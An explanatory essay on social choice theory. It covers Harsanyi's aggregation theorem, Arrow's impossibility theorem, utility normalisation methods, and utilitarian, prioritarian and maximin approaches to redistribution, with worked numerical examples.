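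Convexity is essential here. Suppose the only options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and A and B can't use lotteries. Then (0.4, 0.4) is efficient, but no weights make it the best, since one of the other two always has a higher weighted sum. If A and B can toss a coin to choose between the first two options, they can reach (0.5, 0.5) in expectation, which makes (0.4, 0.4) inefficient.

A group that makes one efficient choice can always describe it as maximising a weighted sum. The theorem is more restrictive when the group makes many choices, because the same weights have to fit all of them. If A and B settle on (0.64, 0.6), perhaps because it leaves them almost equally well off, they have in effect given B 1.2 times A's weight. Suppose they then choose between (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6). The weighted sums are 0.9 + 1.2 × 0.3 = 1.26 and 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 1.22, so they must take the first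 option, which leaves B much worse off than A. If they prefer near-equality in both cases, they can't satisfy Harsanyi's premises.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. It doesn't even give "equal weights" a clear meaning, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Choosing weights therefore requires some way of comparing A's utility with B's. The theorem also covers only one fixed set of preferences, so the weights could change if A's tastes did. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a version that covers many sets of preferences at once. D'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which the group's preferences don't depend on which person has which utility number. That condition is reasonable only if the numbers are already on a common scale.

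The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. According to the post, a system that acts for many people and meets the theorem's premises must maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. Its designers would then have given everyone a weight, explicitly or implicitly.

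### Objections to the premises

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that individuals obey expected utility, but many people make the pair of choices in Allais's example and so have no von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to add up. One answer is to apply the theorem to what is good for each person instead of what each person prefers, as Greaves does in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The premise is then about how good a lottery is for someone, so the choices people make in Allais's example don't refute it. But somebody has to judge what is good for each person, and that judgement may conflict with the person's own.

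People who value equality have a reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries, even if they accept it for outcomes that are certain. In the proof, the joint toss gives computer time to both A and B or to neither, while the separate toss always gives it to only one of them. Someone who cares about equal final results will prefer the joint toss. Pareto indifference requires the group to rank the two tosses equally, so this person will reject the proof at that step.

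Their position can also lead a group to overrule both A and B. If we improve the separate toss slightly, A and B will both prefer it, but the group may still choose the joint toss for the sake of an equality that neither of them values as much as the improvement. The loser of the separate toss may complain afterwards, but they preferred that toss beforehand. This defence of the Pareto condition assumes that A and B agree about the odds. Mongin and Pivato conclude that the theorem doesn't extend well to cases where people assign different probabilities.

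In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the group obeys expected utility. Suppose the group has one indivisible gift for either A or B, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. It can give the gift to A for certain or toss a coin. If the group finds giving it to A and giving it to B equally good, the independence axiom requires it to find the coin toss exactly as good as the sure gift to A. A sum with equal weights also ranks the two options equally, since 1 + 0 = 0.5 + 0.5. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives B a fair chance.

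Unequal weights make his objection stronger. If A's weight is 1.01 and B's is 1, the sure gift to A scores 1.01 and the coin toss scores 1.005. The group must then give the gift to A every time, however small the difference in weight.

A group that agrees with Diamond could rank lotteries by the product of the two people's expected utilities. The coin toss would score 0.25, and a sure gift to either person would score 0. This ranking satisfies Pareto indifference and, if no utility is negative, ranks a lottery higher whenever both people prefer it. It violates only group-level independence, so without that condition, respecting unanimity doesn't force a group to add up utilities.

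Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article, asking in its title whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He argued that people choosing for others should meet, if anything, higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs. If I find two holidays equally good, I have no reason to prefer tossing a coin to picking one. But B can complain of unfair treatment, while my choice of holiday treats no one unfairly, so the comparison with private choice seems to assume what Diamond denies.

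We can also keep expected utility and redescribe the outcomes. If B minds being passed over without a chance, the utilities from the sure gift to A might really be (1, −0.1), and the sum would then favour the coin toss. But if the sure gift is unfair even though it makes B no worse off, the unfairness is like the broken promise that left everyone's utility unchanged, and Pareto indifference prevents the group from counting it.

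A group that prefers the coin toss for its own sake also has to explain why it tosses only once. After the coin has come up for A, the group can again either give the gift to A or toss a coin. It can say that B has already had a chance, which seems right. But then it is ranking options partly by what happened earlier, not only by the outcomes they could still lead to.

Harsanyi's 1953 impartial observer theorem gives a different argument for treating the two options as equal. It concerns an observer who has an equal chance of being A or B, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If the observer follows expected utility theory and would share each person's preferences on becoming that person, the observer ranks outcomes by the average of A's and B's utilities, once they are on a common scale. Diamond's two options are equal for this observer because each offers an even chance of getting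 the gift. The philosopher John Rawls later imagined a similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance", but argued for the option whose worst position is best. Greaves attributes the difference to decision theory, since Harsanyi kept the standard theory and Rawls replaced it. B, who knows which person B is, may object that the observer's even chance is imaginary and does not make up for B's lack of a real one.

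### Is it well-being that the group adds up?

Even if we accept every premise, it isn't obvious that the theorem supports utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians wanted to maximise total well-being, but von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe preferences between lotteries. Sen accepted Harsanyi's proof but called the result "primarily a representation theorem", because it provides no independent measure of how well off people are.

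B's utility function, √(1 − x), shows how the two could differ. B's later hours on the machine may do B less good than the first ones, or every hour may do B the same amount of good and B may simply dislike risk. B would make the same choices either way, so Harsanyi's equally weighted sum would also be the same, x + √(1 − x), and A would get three quarters of the time. But suppose B simply dislikes risk, and an hour does A and B equal good. If well-being is measured by the share of machine time, the total is x + (1 − x) = 1 however they divide the machine, so a classical utilitarian would have no reason to prefer Harsanyi's division to any other.

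Fleurbaey and Mongin also discuss a related argument from Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). We don't have to represent preferences by von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, since any numbers in the right order will do. For example, squaring B's expected utility for every lottery keeps B's lotteries in the right order. The group's ranking is also unchanged, but its formula is now A's utility plus the square root of B's new number. The formula is a plain weighted sum only because we chose von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

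Harsanyi didn't see the point of this criticism. On his view, anyone who accepts the premises will choose policies by maximising a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and refusing to call those utilities welfare only disguises the fact that they are behaving as a utilitarian.

But the name does matter if well-being has a scale of its own, as an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk shows. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the sum is about 3.16. The group therefore prefers the equal distribution, although total well-being is the same in both. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The theorem leads to utilitarianism only if utility rises in a straight line with well-being.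 In that case, a fair double-or-quits bet on all of someone's well-being must be as good for them as keeping what they have. The philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight, and most people would surely agree.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that well-being had no precise scale before decision theory. She compares it to the size of cubic packages. We can easily say which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Similarly, people could say which life was better for someone, but the word "well-being" didn't single out one measure of how much better. Harsanyi was therefore free to make it precise by using von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, as a physicist might decide that "mass" will mean rest mass. Greaves accepts that this supports only a weighted sum, and that the theorem doesn't show that the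 weights are equal.

Her argument depends on there being no better scale. One rival assumes that well-being is happiness and counts the smallest differences in happiness between two states. Greaves objects that these steps may not matter equally, while a scale based on lotteries at least reflects how important each change is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe another rival, which compares two states by how many years in the worse one are as good as a year in the better one, but this assumes that well-being adds up over time. None of these scales is clearly right. Still, it seems to make sense to say that B's last hour does B as much good as the first and that B just hates gambling. If that is possible, well-being has some structure that choices between lotteries don't reveal, and Sen's objection stands.

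Fleurbaey and Mongin grant Sen the independent scale of well-being but argue that Harsanyi's conclusion still holds. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, on whatever scale is the right one, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. They prove that, if the possible combinations of people's well-being levels are varied enough, each person's well-being must itself be a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for that person. Anyone else who satisfies the premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

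We can see why by supposing again that B simply dislikes risk and that well-being is just the share of machine time each person gets. If half the machine's time is available, A can get all of it, B can get all of it, or they can split it and get a quarter of the machine's time each. Total well-being is 0.5 in all three cases, so a classical utilitarian ranks them equally. If this utilitarian satisfied Harsanyi's premises, a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities would have to give the same ranking. That sum is 0.5w_A if A gets the time, about 0.71w_B if B gets it, and 0.25w_A + 0.5w_B if they share it. Sharing is as good as giving it all to A only if w_A is 2w_B, and giving it all to B is as good as giving it all to A only if w_A is about 1.41w_B. No positive weights meet both requirements, so this utilitarian can't satisfy Harsanyi's premises.

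Greaves rejects this argument too, because it treats well-being as having a definite scale before anyone has chosen one. But the two replies work well as alternatives. If well-being has no scale of its own, Harsanyi's is a reasonable one to adopt. If it does, a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises must conclude that it matches his scale.

Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that a critic can still reject the premises, and a utilitarian who thinks B is too cautious has a reason to do so. B prefers a guaranteed share of just over a quarter of the machine's time to a coin toss for all of it, though the toss would give B almost twice as much time on average. If B's good consists in time on the machine, the utilitarian would choose the toss for B. When A's prospects are the same either way, this choice violates the Pareto principle over lotteries and overrules B in a matter that affects nobody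 else.

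## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem gives a group a weighted sum but not the weights, and we can't derive them from the utility numbers. Suppose we write B's utility as 10√(1 − x) instead of √(1 − x). The new sum, x + 10√(1 − x), is highest at x = 0. A's share falls from three quarters of the machine to nothing, though neither person's preferences have changed.

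Adding a constant to B's numbers has no such effect, because it raises the sum by the same amount for every division. A sum therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, contrasts it with maximin, the rule that ranks options by the utility of whoever is worst off. Maximin needs comparable levels. On the original scales it gives A about 62% of the machine, which leaves both people with a utility of about 0.62. If we add 0.5 to all of B's numbers, it gives A about 87%, while the sum still gives A 75%. (The Nash solution, a bargaining rule, avoids the problem because changes of zero or unit don't affect it.)

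### Arrow's theorem

Many economists came to think that no common unit of utility existed. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) traces this view to Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". If Robbins was right, a group has to base its decisions on its members' separate rankings, much as an election does.

Majority voting is an obvious way to do that, but it can fail badly when people are dividing something. Suppose three people must share 12 hours of computer time, and each wants as much as possible:

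| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 7 hours | 5 hours | 0 hours |
| Plan Q | 0 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours |
| Plan R | 5 hours | 0 hours | 7 hours |

The second and third people prefer Q to P, the first and third prefer R to Q, and the first and second prefer P to R. Each plan loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting doesn't give the group a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered cycles of this kind in 1785.

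In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He set out some conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings |
| Social ordering | The group's ranking is complete and transitive |
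| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y |
| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose strict preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y |

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all five.

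Majority voting violates the social ordering condition. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, violates independence. Suppose voters rank four options, giving 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last. One voter ranks them p, q, r, s and two others rank them q, p, r, s, so q beats p by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves q from second place to last, q drops to 9 points and p wins, even though no voter has changed how they rank p against q.

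We could also give up unrestricted domain. If everyone's preferences fit along a single line, such as left to right in politics, and the number of voters is odd, majority voting produces no cycles. But the three people sharing the computer each want more time on it for themselves, which is enough to produce a cycle.

### Sen's diagnosis

Sen blamed Arrow's impossibility result on the exclusion of interpersonal comparisons. In 1970 he proved that the result still holds if the group knows everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities but can't compare them between people.

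The extra numbers don't help because, under independence, the group can use only the numbers for x and y when it ranks those two. Suppose B's utility is 0 for x and 10 for y. If B's zero and unit are arbitrary, then 0 and 1 represent B's preferences equally well, and so do 0 and 0.001. Any two numbers in the same order will do, so the group learns only that B prefers y to x.

Mongin's version of Harsanyi's theorem leads to the same result. If the group's ranking satisfies independence, Pareto indifference and expected utility for every set of individual utilities, the same weights must apply to every set. Suppose A prefers x, B prefers y, and both have positive weights. Multiplying B's utilities by a large enough factor makes the group prefer y, and multiplying them by a small enough positive factor makes it prefer x. If such changes of unit must not affect the ranking, only one person can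 have a positive weight, and that person is a dictator.

Arrow's impossibility no longer holds if we can compare different people's utilities. The utilitarian sum satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions if utilities have a common unit, and maximin satisfies them if we can compare only levels. Sen stresses that comparisons also allow rules that are sensitive to inequality, which the utilitarian sum is not. But Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even if we can compare both levels and differences, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

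The comparisons don't have to be exact. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans. We can accept that without matching everyone's utilities one to one. Suppose we know only that a unit of B's utility matters between 0.8 and 1.2 times as much as a unit of A's. For every weight in that range, giving A 84% of the machine produces a higher sum than giving A more, and giving A 64% produces a higher sum than giving A less. We can therefore rule out every division outside those limits, but we can't choose between the ones inside them.

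We still have to decide what to compare. Sen doubts that pleasure and desire are always good measures, because people in lasting poverty or under oppression may come to want only what they can get, and so may be largely satisfied while still deprived. Rawls compared people's shares of "primary goods", which are resources useful for almost any purpose. Sen would compare what people are able to do and be, since a disabled person may need more resources to live equally well. Neither approach relies only on people's own preferences.

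A shared vocabulary can also provide a scale. If an odd number of people grade options from "terrible" to "excellent", the group can rank the options by the median grade each receives. This method satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if people have very different standards for each grade, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

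Most theorists no longer accept that interpersonal comparisons are strictly necessary, because a group can give up independence instead, as in the Borda count. Baccelli replies that giving up independence reintroduces comparisons. This seems right about the Borda count, which involves a crude interpersonal comparison. If a voter ranks two options between p and q, the gap between p and q is three points, and it counts three times as much as a one-point gap in somebody else's ranking.

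### Four children's toys and one child's life

*Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce 2021) gives an example of what rankings leave out. Someone has to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better. The chooser then learns that the four will get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 each under y, while the fifth has an illness that will kill her painfully under x but that doctors will cure under y. Anyone would now switch to y, though no child's ranking has changed.

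In a second version, the messenger reports only how the children responded. The first four barely cared and wanted to get back to playing, while the fifth expected x to cause her a crisis from which she might never recover. Pearce says he would be inclined to switch here too. He also notes that independence plays no role in the example, because there are only two options and so no others for the group to ignore. The problem arises earlier, when the group decides to consider only rankings.

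Peitler and Schlag use the example to show where information about intensity could come from. They add four options that are conceivable but not available. In each, one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. Every child's loss of a toy can now be compared with that child's own death. Suppose each child's utility is 0 for dying and 1 for having 1,001 toys, and each child values y at 0.999. The total is 4 for x and 4.995 for y, so a sum favours saving the fifth child.

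### Equal ranges

This calculation uses range normalisation, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. If uᵢ is person i's utility, the normalised utility is

(uᵢ − lowest uᵢ) / (highest uᵢ − lowest uᵢ).

Relative utilitarianism adds up these normalised utilities. If we multiply B's numbers by ten, both the top and the bottom of the fraction grow tenfold, so B's normalised utilities stay the same. A's and B's original scales already run from 0 to 1, so A still gets three quarters of the machine.

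The lowest and highest utilities depend on which options we include. Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems, one for each of the obvious choices. They start from stronger versions of Arrow's requirements: the group obeys expected utility, satisfies strong Pareto and treats people anonymously. They then distinguish two limits on what the group may consider. Independence, in their version, prevents people's preferences about options off the menu from affecting how the group ranks the options on it. Menu independence requires that removing an option from the menu never changes the ranking of the rest. Arrow assumed menu independence without stating it, since he had society choose from every menu using a single ranking. No rule can satisfy all these requirements together, but it is enough to weaken either of the two limits:

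| | Keeps in full | Weakens | Range runs over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theorem | Independence | Menu independence | The options on the menu |
| Second theorem | Menu independence | Independence | All possible options |

Both theorems weaken a condition in the same way. An option is "comparable" to some others if, for each person, some lottery over those others would be exactly as good, meaning that the option is no better than that person's best among the others and no worse than their worst. The weaker conditions let the group ignore only comparable options, so an option that extends somebody's range may affect the ranking.

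The proofs use Harsanyi's theorem to get a weighted sum, then show that the weights are equal. They consider an imaginary option for each person that is best for that person and worst for everyone else. On the normalised scales, each such option's value to the group equals the weight of the person it favours. These cases differ only in the names of the people and the options, so the group must be indifferent between them, and the weights must be equal. The theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, partly to leave room for these imaginary ones. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens had derived the rule in the second theorem from different conditions in 1999.

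The two rules disagree about the kindergarten. If x and y are the only options available, the first rule gives each child 1 for their preferred option and 0 for the other, so x wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. With two options, this rule is majority voting. The second rule takes into account the conceivable deaths of the other children and picks y.

### The cost of depending on the menu

Suppose A values options x, y and z at 1, 0 and 0, while B values them at 0, 1 and 10. If only x and y are on the menu, B's range runs from 0 to 1, and the two options tie at 1 each. Adding z stretches B's range to 10, so y is now worth only 0.1 to B:

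| Menu | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 | 1 | Not available |
| x, y and z | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The group now ranks x above y, though nobody has changed their mind about either. B loses influence over the choice between x and y because B likes z so much. This also gives power to whoever chooses the list of options, since a chair who favours x over y can break the tie by adding z.

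Even a guaranteed minimum share can change the result. Suppose a new policy guarantees B at least a quarter of the machine, which is what B was going to get anyway. A's best available utility is now 0.75 and B's worst is 0.5, so normalising over the new menu gives B's original utility 1.5 times the weight of A's. The best division then gives A about 44% of the machine instead of 75%, even though the policy removed only options that the rule wasn't going to choose.

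Normalising over all possible options avoids such shifts. If B's range always includes z, x beats y whether or not z is available. But the group's choice between x and y then depends on how much B likes z, even when z is unavailable. If B's utility for z fell from 10 to 1, x and y would tie again.

Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve together, and for cases where nobody knows people's preferences about other options. They recommend the wider version for public policy, because governments often make a series of yes-or-no decisions that should be consistent with each other. They warn that a planner who could choose the context freely could justify almost any decision. The wider version doesn't entirely remove this freedom, because somebody still has to decide what counts as possible. If the planner left out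 the deaths of the first four children, those children's scales would run from 1,000 toys to 1,001, and x would win again.

Peitler and Schlag use an example of price discrimination to compare equal ranges with money as a common scale. A monopolist could charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay. The single price lowers the students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the dollar total is higher. To normalise, they divide each group's surplus by its surplus at a price of zero, which equals the production cost in this example. The students drop from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, the normalised total is higher with separate prices. If students make up less than about 29% of the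 customers, it is higher with the single price. A dollar total gives more weight to people who would pay more, often because they are richer, while equal ranges give each person the same weight.

### Equal variance

Another method divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have a variance of 1. This equalises their spread across all the options instead of the distance between the best and the worst. In the last example, with the three options counting equally, the standard deviation is about 0.47 for A and 4.5 for B. The total is then 2.12 for x, 0.22 for y and 2.22 for z, so z now ranks above x, with which it tied when we equalised the ranges.

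This method uses more information than the two ends of the scale, but it requires a probability or weight for each option, and the result can depend on how we list the options. If we count z twice because it comes in two trivially different versions, the total for x rises to 2.31 and the total for z falls to 2.10, so x wins. We could split a single option's weight between the two versions, but then somebody has to judge which options count as the same. Equal ranges don't have this problem, because a duplicate never changes anyone's best or worst option.

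### Exaggeration

Normalising stops people from gaining influence by multiplying all their numbers by ten, but they can still gain by misreporting the options between their best and worst. Suppose A values p, q and r at 1, 0.6 and 0, and B values them at 0.5, 1 and 0. Honest reports give p a total of 1.5 and q a total of 1.6, so q wins. If A reports 0 for q, q's total drops to 1 and p wins. B can respond by reporting 0 for p, which makes p and q tie. Normalising thus encourages people to report every option as either 1 or 0. People who rate an AI system's answers may have a similar incentive.

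Equal variance penalises extreme reports, since a larger spread shrinks all of a person's numbers. Its supporters argue that honest reporting is the best strategy under this method if everyone agrees how likely each option is to win. But in this example A knows what B will report, and A's lie still works. It reduces A's contribution to p from about 2.43 to 2.12 but removes A's contribution to q altogether, so p wins. The Borda count has the same weakness, and Borda is said to have answered a complaint about it by saying that he had designed his method for honest people.

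### Utility monsters and unequal stakes

Some people may really get more out of resources than others. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gains so much from whatever it receives that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. If B's factor of ten represented a real difference in well-being instead of a change of unit, B would be a milder version of the utility monster, and classical utilitarianism would give B the whole machine.

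Sen's objection concerns the opposite case, a person who gets less utility from the same resources, perhaps because of a disability. If B got half as much utility from any amount of computer time, maximizing the new sum, x + 0.5√(1 − x), would reduce B's share of the machine from 25% to about 6%. The allocation would add to the disadvantage B already had from the disability.

Equal ranges prevent both results, because A and B each have a range of 1 however much they get from the machine. No one can then gain more than one unit from a choice that makes others worse off. The closest the method allows to a utility monster is a person who values one option at 1 and every other at 0, and two people who each gain a little over half a unit from another option can still outweigh that person.

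But the same limit applies to people with good reasons for wanting more weight. Suppose a committee is choosing where to hold its meetings. For most members the worst location means a slightly longer walk, while for one it means a building she can't enter. If we normalise over the available locations, her exclusion counts for no more than one colleague's longest walk. Including worse possibilities for everyone helps, because the longer walk then takes up only a small part of the others' scales. But people's full ranges may still be unequal. Pearce mentions that the sick child might conceivably be so depressed that she hardly prefers life to death, and we couldn't detect this from the normalised numbers.

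Peitler and Schlag's argument for equal weights is good if all we have are people's preferences over lotteries. Two people with the same normalised utilities are then indistinguishable, and we have no reason to favour either. The argument is much weaker once we know that one person has more at stake, as we do after the messenger has spoken. Someone who still wants equal ranges can argue that everyone is entitled to the same influence, however much the decision matters to them. Most people accept that argument for elections, where nobody could check each voter's claims about what is at stake. It's hard to accept for the kindergarten, where it would let four children outvote the fifth to get one more toy each.

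## When a utilitarian sum takes from some to give to others

If we put people's utilities on a common scale and weight everyone equally, maximizing the sum can require utilitarian redistribution, which moves resources from some people to others to raise total utility. In the best-known cases it takes from the rich, but it can also take from people who are already worse off.

### The case for taking from the rich

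Marginal utility is the extra utility someone gets from one more unit of a resource. It usually diminishes as they get more, because people meet their most pressing needs first. Suppose A has 81 units of money, B has 9, and each person's utility is the square root of what they have. A's utility is 9 and B's is 3, for a total of 12. One more unit would add about 0.06 to A's utility and 0.16 to B's, so moving a unit from A to B raises the total. Further transfers keep raising it until A and B have 45 units each, when the total is about 13.4. By then, A has lost 2.3 units of utility and B has gained 3.7.

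The total is highest when everyone's marginal utility is equal. In this example that also makes A and B equally well off, but only because they have the same utility function. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity".

The argument was once popular among economists. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, quotes Paul Samuelson's remark that Alfred Marshall, Francis Edgeworth and others tended to think incomes under capitalism were too unequal, because they believed people were much alike and their utilities could be added. Robbins's attack on interpersonal comparisons removed that premise. If nobody can compare A's loss with B's gain, the rise from 12 to 13.4 is meaningless.

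Even if we accept the comparison, redistribution may shrink the total amount of money. Taxes and benefits cost money to run and can lead people to work less. Equitable Growth's *Calculating the leak in Okun's bucket* describes how the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water from rich to poor in a leaky bucket, and asked how much water we would be willing to lose.

Suppose half of every transfer disappears. If A gives up t units, the total utility is

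√(81 − t) + √(9 + t/2).

Each unit taken from A now gives B only half a unit, so the transfer should stop when B's marginal utility is twice A's. With square-root utilities, that happens when A has four times as much as B. The best transfer is therefore 15, which leaves A with 66 and B with 16.5, for a total utility of about 12.19. At the start, B's marginal utility is three times A's, so if two thirds or more of each transfer were lost, the best transfer would be zero.

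### Unequal capacity to benefit

Now suppose A and B have 100 units to share, and B gets half as much utility as A from any amount, perhaps because of a disability. The sum of their utilities is √a + ½√b, where a and b are their shares. It is highest when A gets 80 and B gets 20, which gives them utilities of about 8.9 and 2.2. As with the computer time, maximizing the sum adds to the disadvantage B already had. Sen objects that utilitarian choices depend only on how much people would gain, not on how well off they are.

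The objection doesn't apply to every disability. Suppose B's utility were √(b − 30) because B had to spend 30 units on equipment before benefiting from the rest. Maximizing the sum would then give B 65 and A 35, and they would be equally well off. The problem arises when someone is worse off and also gains less from each extra unit.

A utilitarian could double B's numbers to reflect the moral importance of B's needs, and maximising the sum would then mean dividing the money equally. But the numbers would no longer measure how much each person benefits. They would already include a judgement about who should get what, so adding them up would only restate that judgement.

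*Rawls versus Bentham* (Sen, 1974) states this objection as the Weak Equity Axiom: if one person is worse off than another whenever their incomes are equal, the best division must not give that person less income. The proof that utilitarianism violates the axiom generalises our example. If B's utility is always m times what A's would be with the same income, and m is less than 1, their marginal utilities are equal only when A has more income.

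### Giving priority to the worse off

Maximin, which maximizes the worst-off person's utility, would give A 20 of the 100 units and B 80, the reverse of the utilitarian shares. Both would then have a utility of about 4.5.

Maximin often produces ties. Utilities of (3, 50, 50) tie with (3, 3, 3), although the first outcome is a Pareto improvement on the second. Leximin, the lexical form of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off, and so on. Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off resembles these rules, but he applied it to shares of primary goods rather than utility.

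Prioritarianism lies between the sum and maximin. It ranks outcomes by g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ), where u is a person's well-being and g is a concave function, which rises more slowly as u gets larger. *On giving priority to the worse off* (Parfit, 1991) bases priority on the diminishing moral importance of utility itself, which is different from the diminishing marginal utility of money. The square root that turns B's money into utility describes B, but taking the square root of that utility as well is a judgement about how much B's gains should count.

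The strength of the priority depends on g. If we treat utility as well-being, the rules give these results for unequal capacity and for the leaky transfer from 81 and 9:

| Rule | Shares of 100 (A, B) | Utilities | Holdings after leaky transfer (A, B) | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 80, 20 | 8.94, 2.24 | 66, 16.5 | 8.12, 4.06 |
| Prioritarian, g = √u | 61.4, 38.6 | 7.83, 3.11 | 55.2, 21.9 | 7.43, 4.68 |
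| Prioritarian, g = log u | 50, 50 | 7.07, 3.54 | 49.5, 24.75 | 7.04, 4.97 |
| Maximin | 20, 80 | 4.47, 4.47 | 33, 33 | 5.74, 5.74 |

The square-root version still gives B less money than A, so a moderate prioritarian can violate the Weak Equity Axiom too. Maximin allows large losses. Under maximin in the leaky case, A loses 48 units so that B can gain 24, which lowers total utility from 12 to about 11.5. If 95% of each transfer disappeared, A would lose about 69 units so that B could gain about 3.

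Many of these rules satisfy a weaker condition, the Pigou-Dalton principle. In *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, Adler (2013) defines it as favouring a transfer from someone with more of a good to someone with less, provided that nothing is lost, the two don't swap ranks and nobody else's holdings change. If the good is well-being, the principle ranks (8, 4) above (9, 3). The utilitarian sum violates the principle because it is 12 in both cases and so ranks them equally, whereas prioritarianism and leximin satisfy it. The principle doesn't rank the outcomes of our leaky transfer, because B gains less money than A loses.

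*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) discusses Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb where the first child would flourish or to a city where the second could get special treatment, and the first child would gain more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Suppose the suburb would raise the first child's well-being from 64 to 81, while the city would raise the second's from 1 to 9. The suburb adds 17 to the sum and the city adds 8, so a utilitarian chooses the suburb. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of well-being counts these gains as 1 and 2, and so chooses the city. If the suburb raised the first child to 121, this prioritarian would choose the suburb, but someone following maximin would still choose the city.

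Parfit distinguished this view from valuing equality for its own sake. If equality is good in itself, making everyone as badly off as the second child would be an improvement in one respect, even though nobody would benefit. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. Prioritarians avoid it because they give extra weight to helping people who are badly off but no weight to equality itself.

But prioritarianism conflicts with Harsanyi's Pareto condition for lotteries. Suppose B can have a well-being of 30 for certain or a coin toss between 64 and 0, and nobody else is affected. If B maximises expected well-being, B prefers the toss, which has an expected well-being of 32. A prioritarian who maximises the expected square root of well-being scores the toss at 4 and the certain option at about 5.5, so chooses the certain option against B's preference.

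Leximin has a more serious problem, because it ignores both the size of people's gains and the number of people who lose. It ranks (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1). Sen considers limiting it to cases in which only two people have anything at stake, so that one person's claim needn't outweigh a million others. The limit doesn't work if the group's ranking must be transitive. The limited rule ranks (1.1, 2, 10) above (1, 10, 10), which differs only in the first two people's utilities. It also ranks (1.2, 2, 2) above (1.1, 2, 10), which differs only in the first and third. By transitivity, the group must rank (1.2, 2, 2) above (1, 10, 10), and we could extend the chain to any number of losers.

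### Weights that keep the existing distribution

A weighted sum can also block redistribution if we choose the weights for that purpose. When A has 81 units and B has 9, B's marginal utility is three times A's. If we give A's utility three times the weight of B's, an extra unit adds the same amount to the weighted sum whoever gets it, so the existing distribution counts as the best one. Its weighted total is 3 × 9 + 3 = 30, compared with about 26.8 if they have 45 each.

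These are called Negishi weights, after the economist Takashi Negishi. He proved that a competitive market's outcome maximises a weighted sum in which each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income. The weights are a convenient way to calculate what a market would do.

Many climate-economics models use them for regions of the world. Stanton explains that a model that added up regional utilities without weights or limits on transfers would equalise incomes between regions as part of its climate policy. Modellers therefore run the model once without trade or transfers, calculate each region's marginal utility in each period, and run it again with the inverses as weights. She quotes one group who feared that climate change would otherwise be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

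Stanton objects that these models count a dollar as worth less to richer future generations but not to richer regions today. Calling the result optimal is also circular, since we could choose weights that make any other efficient point on a convex frontier optimal.

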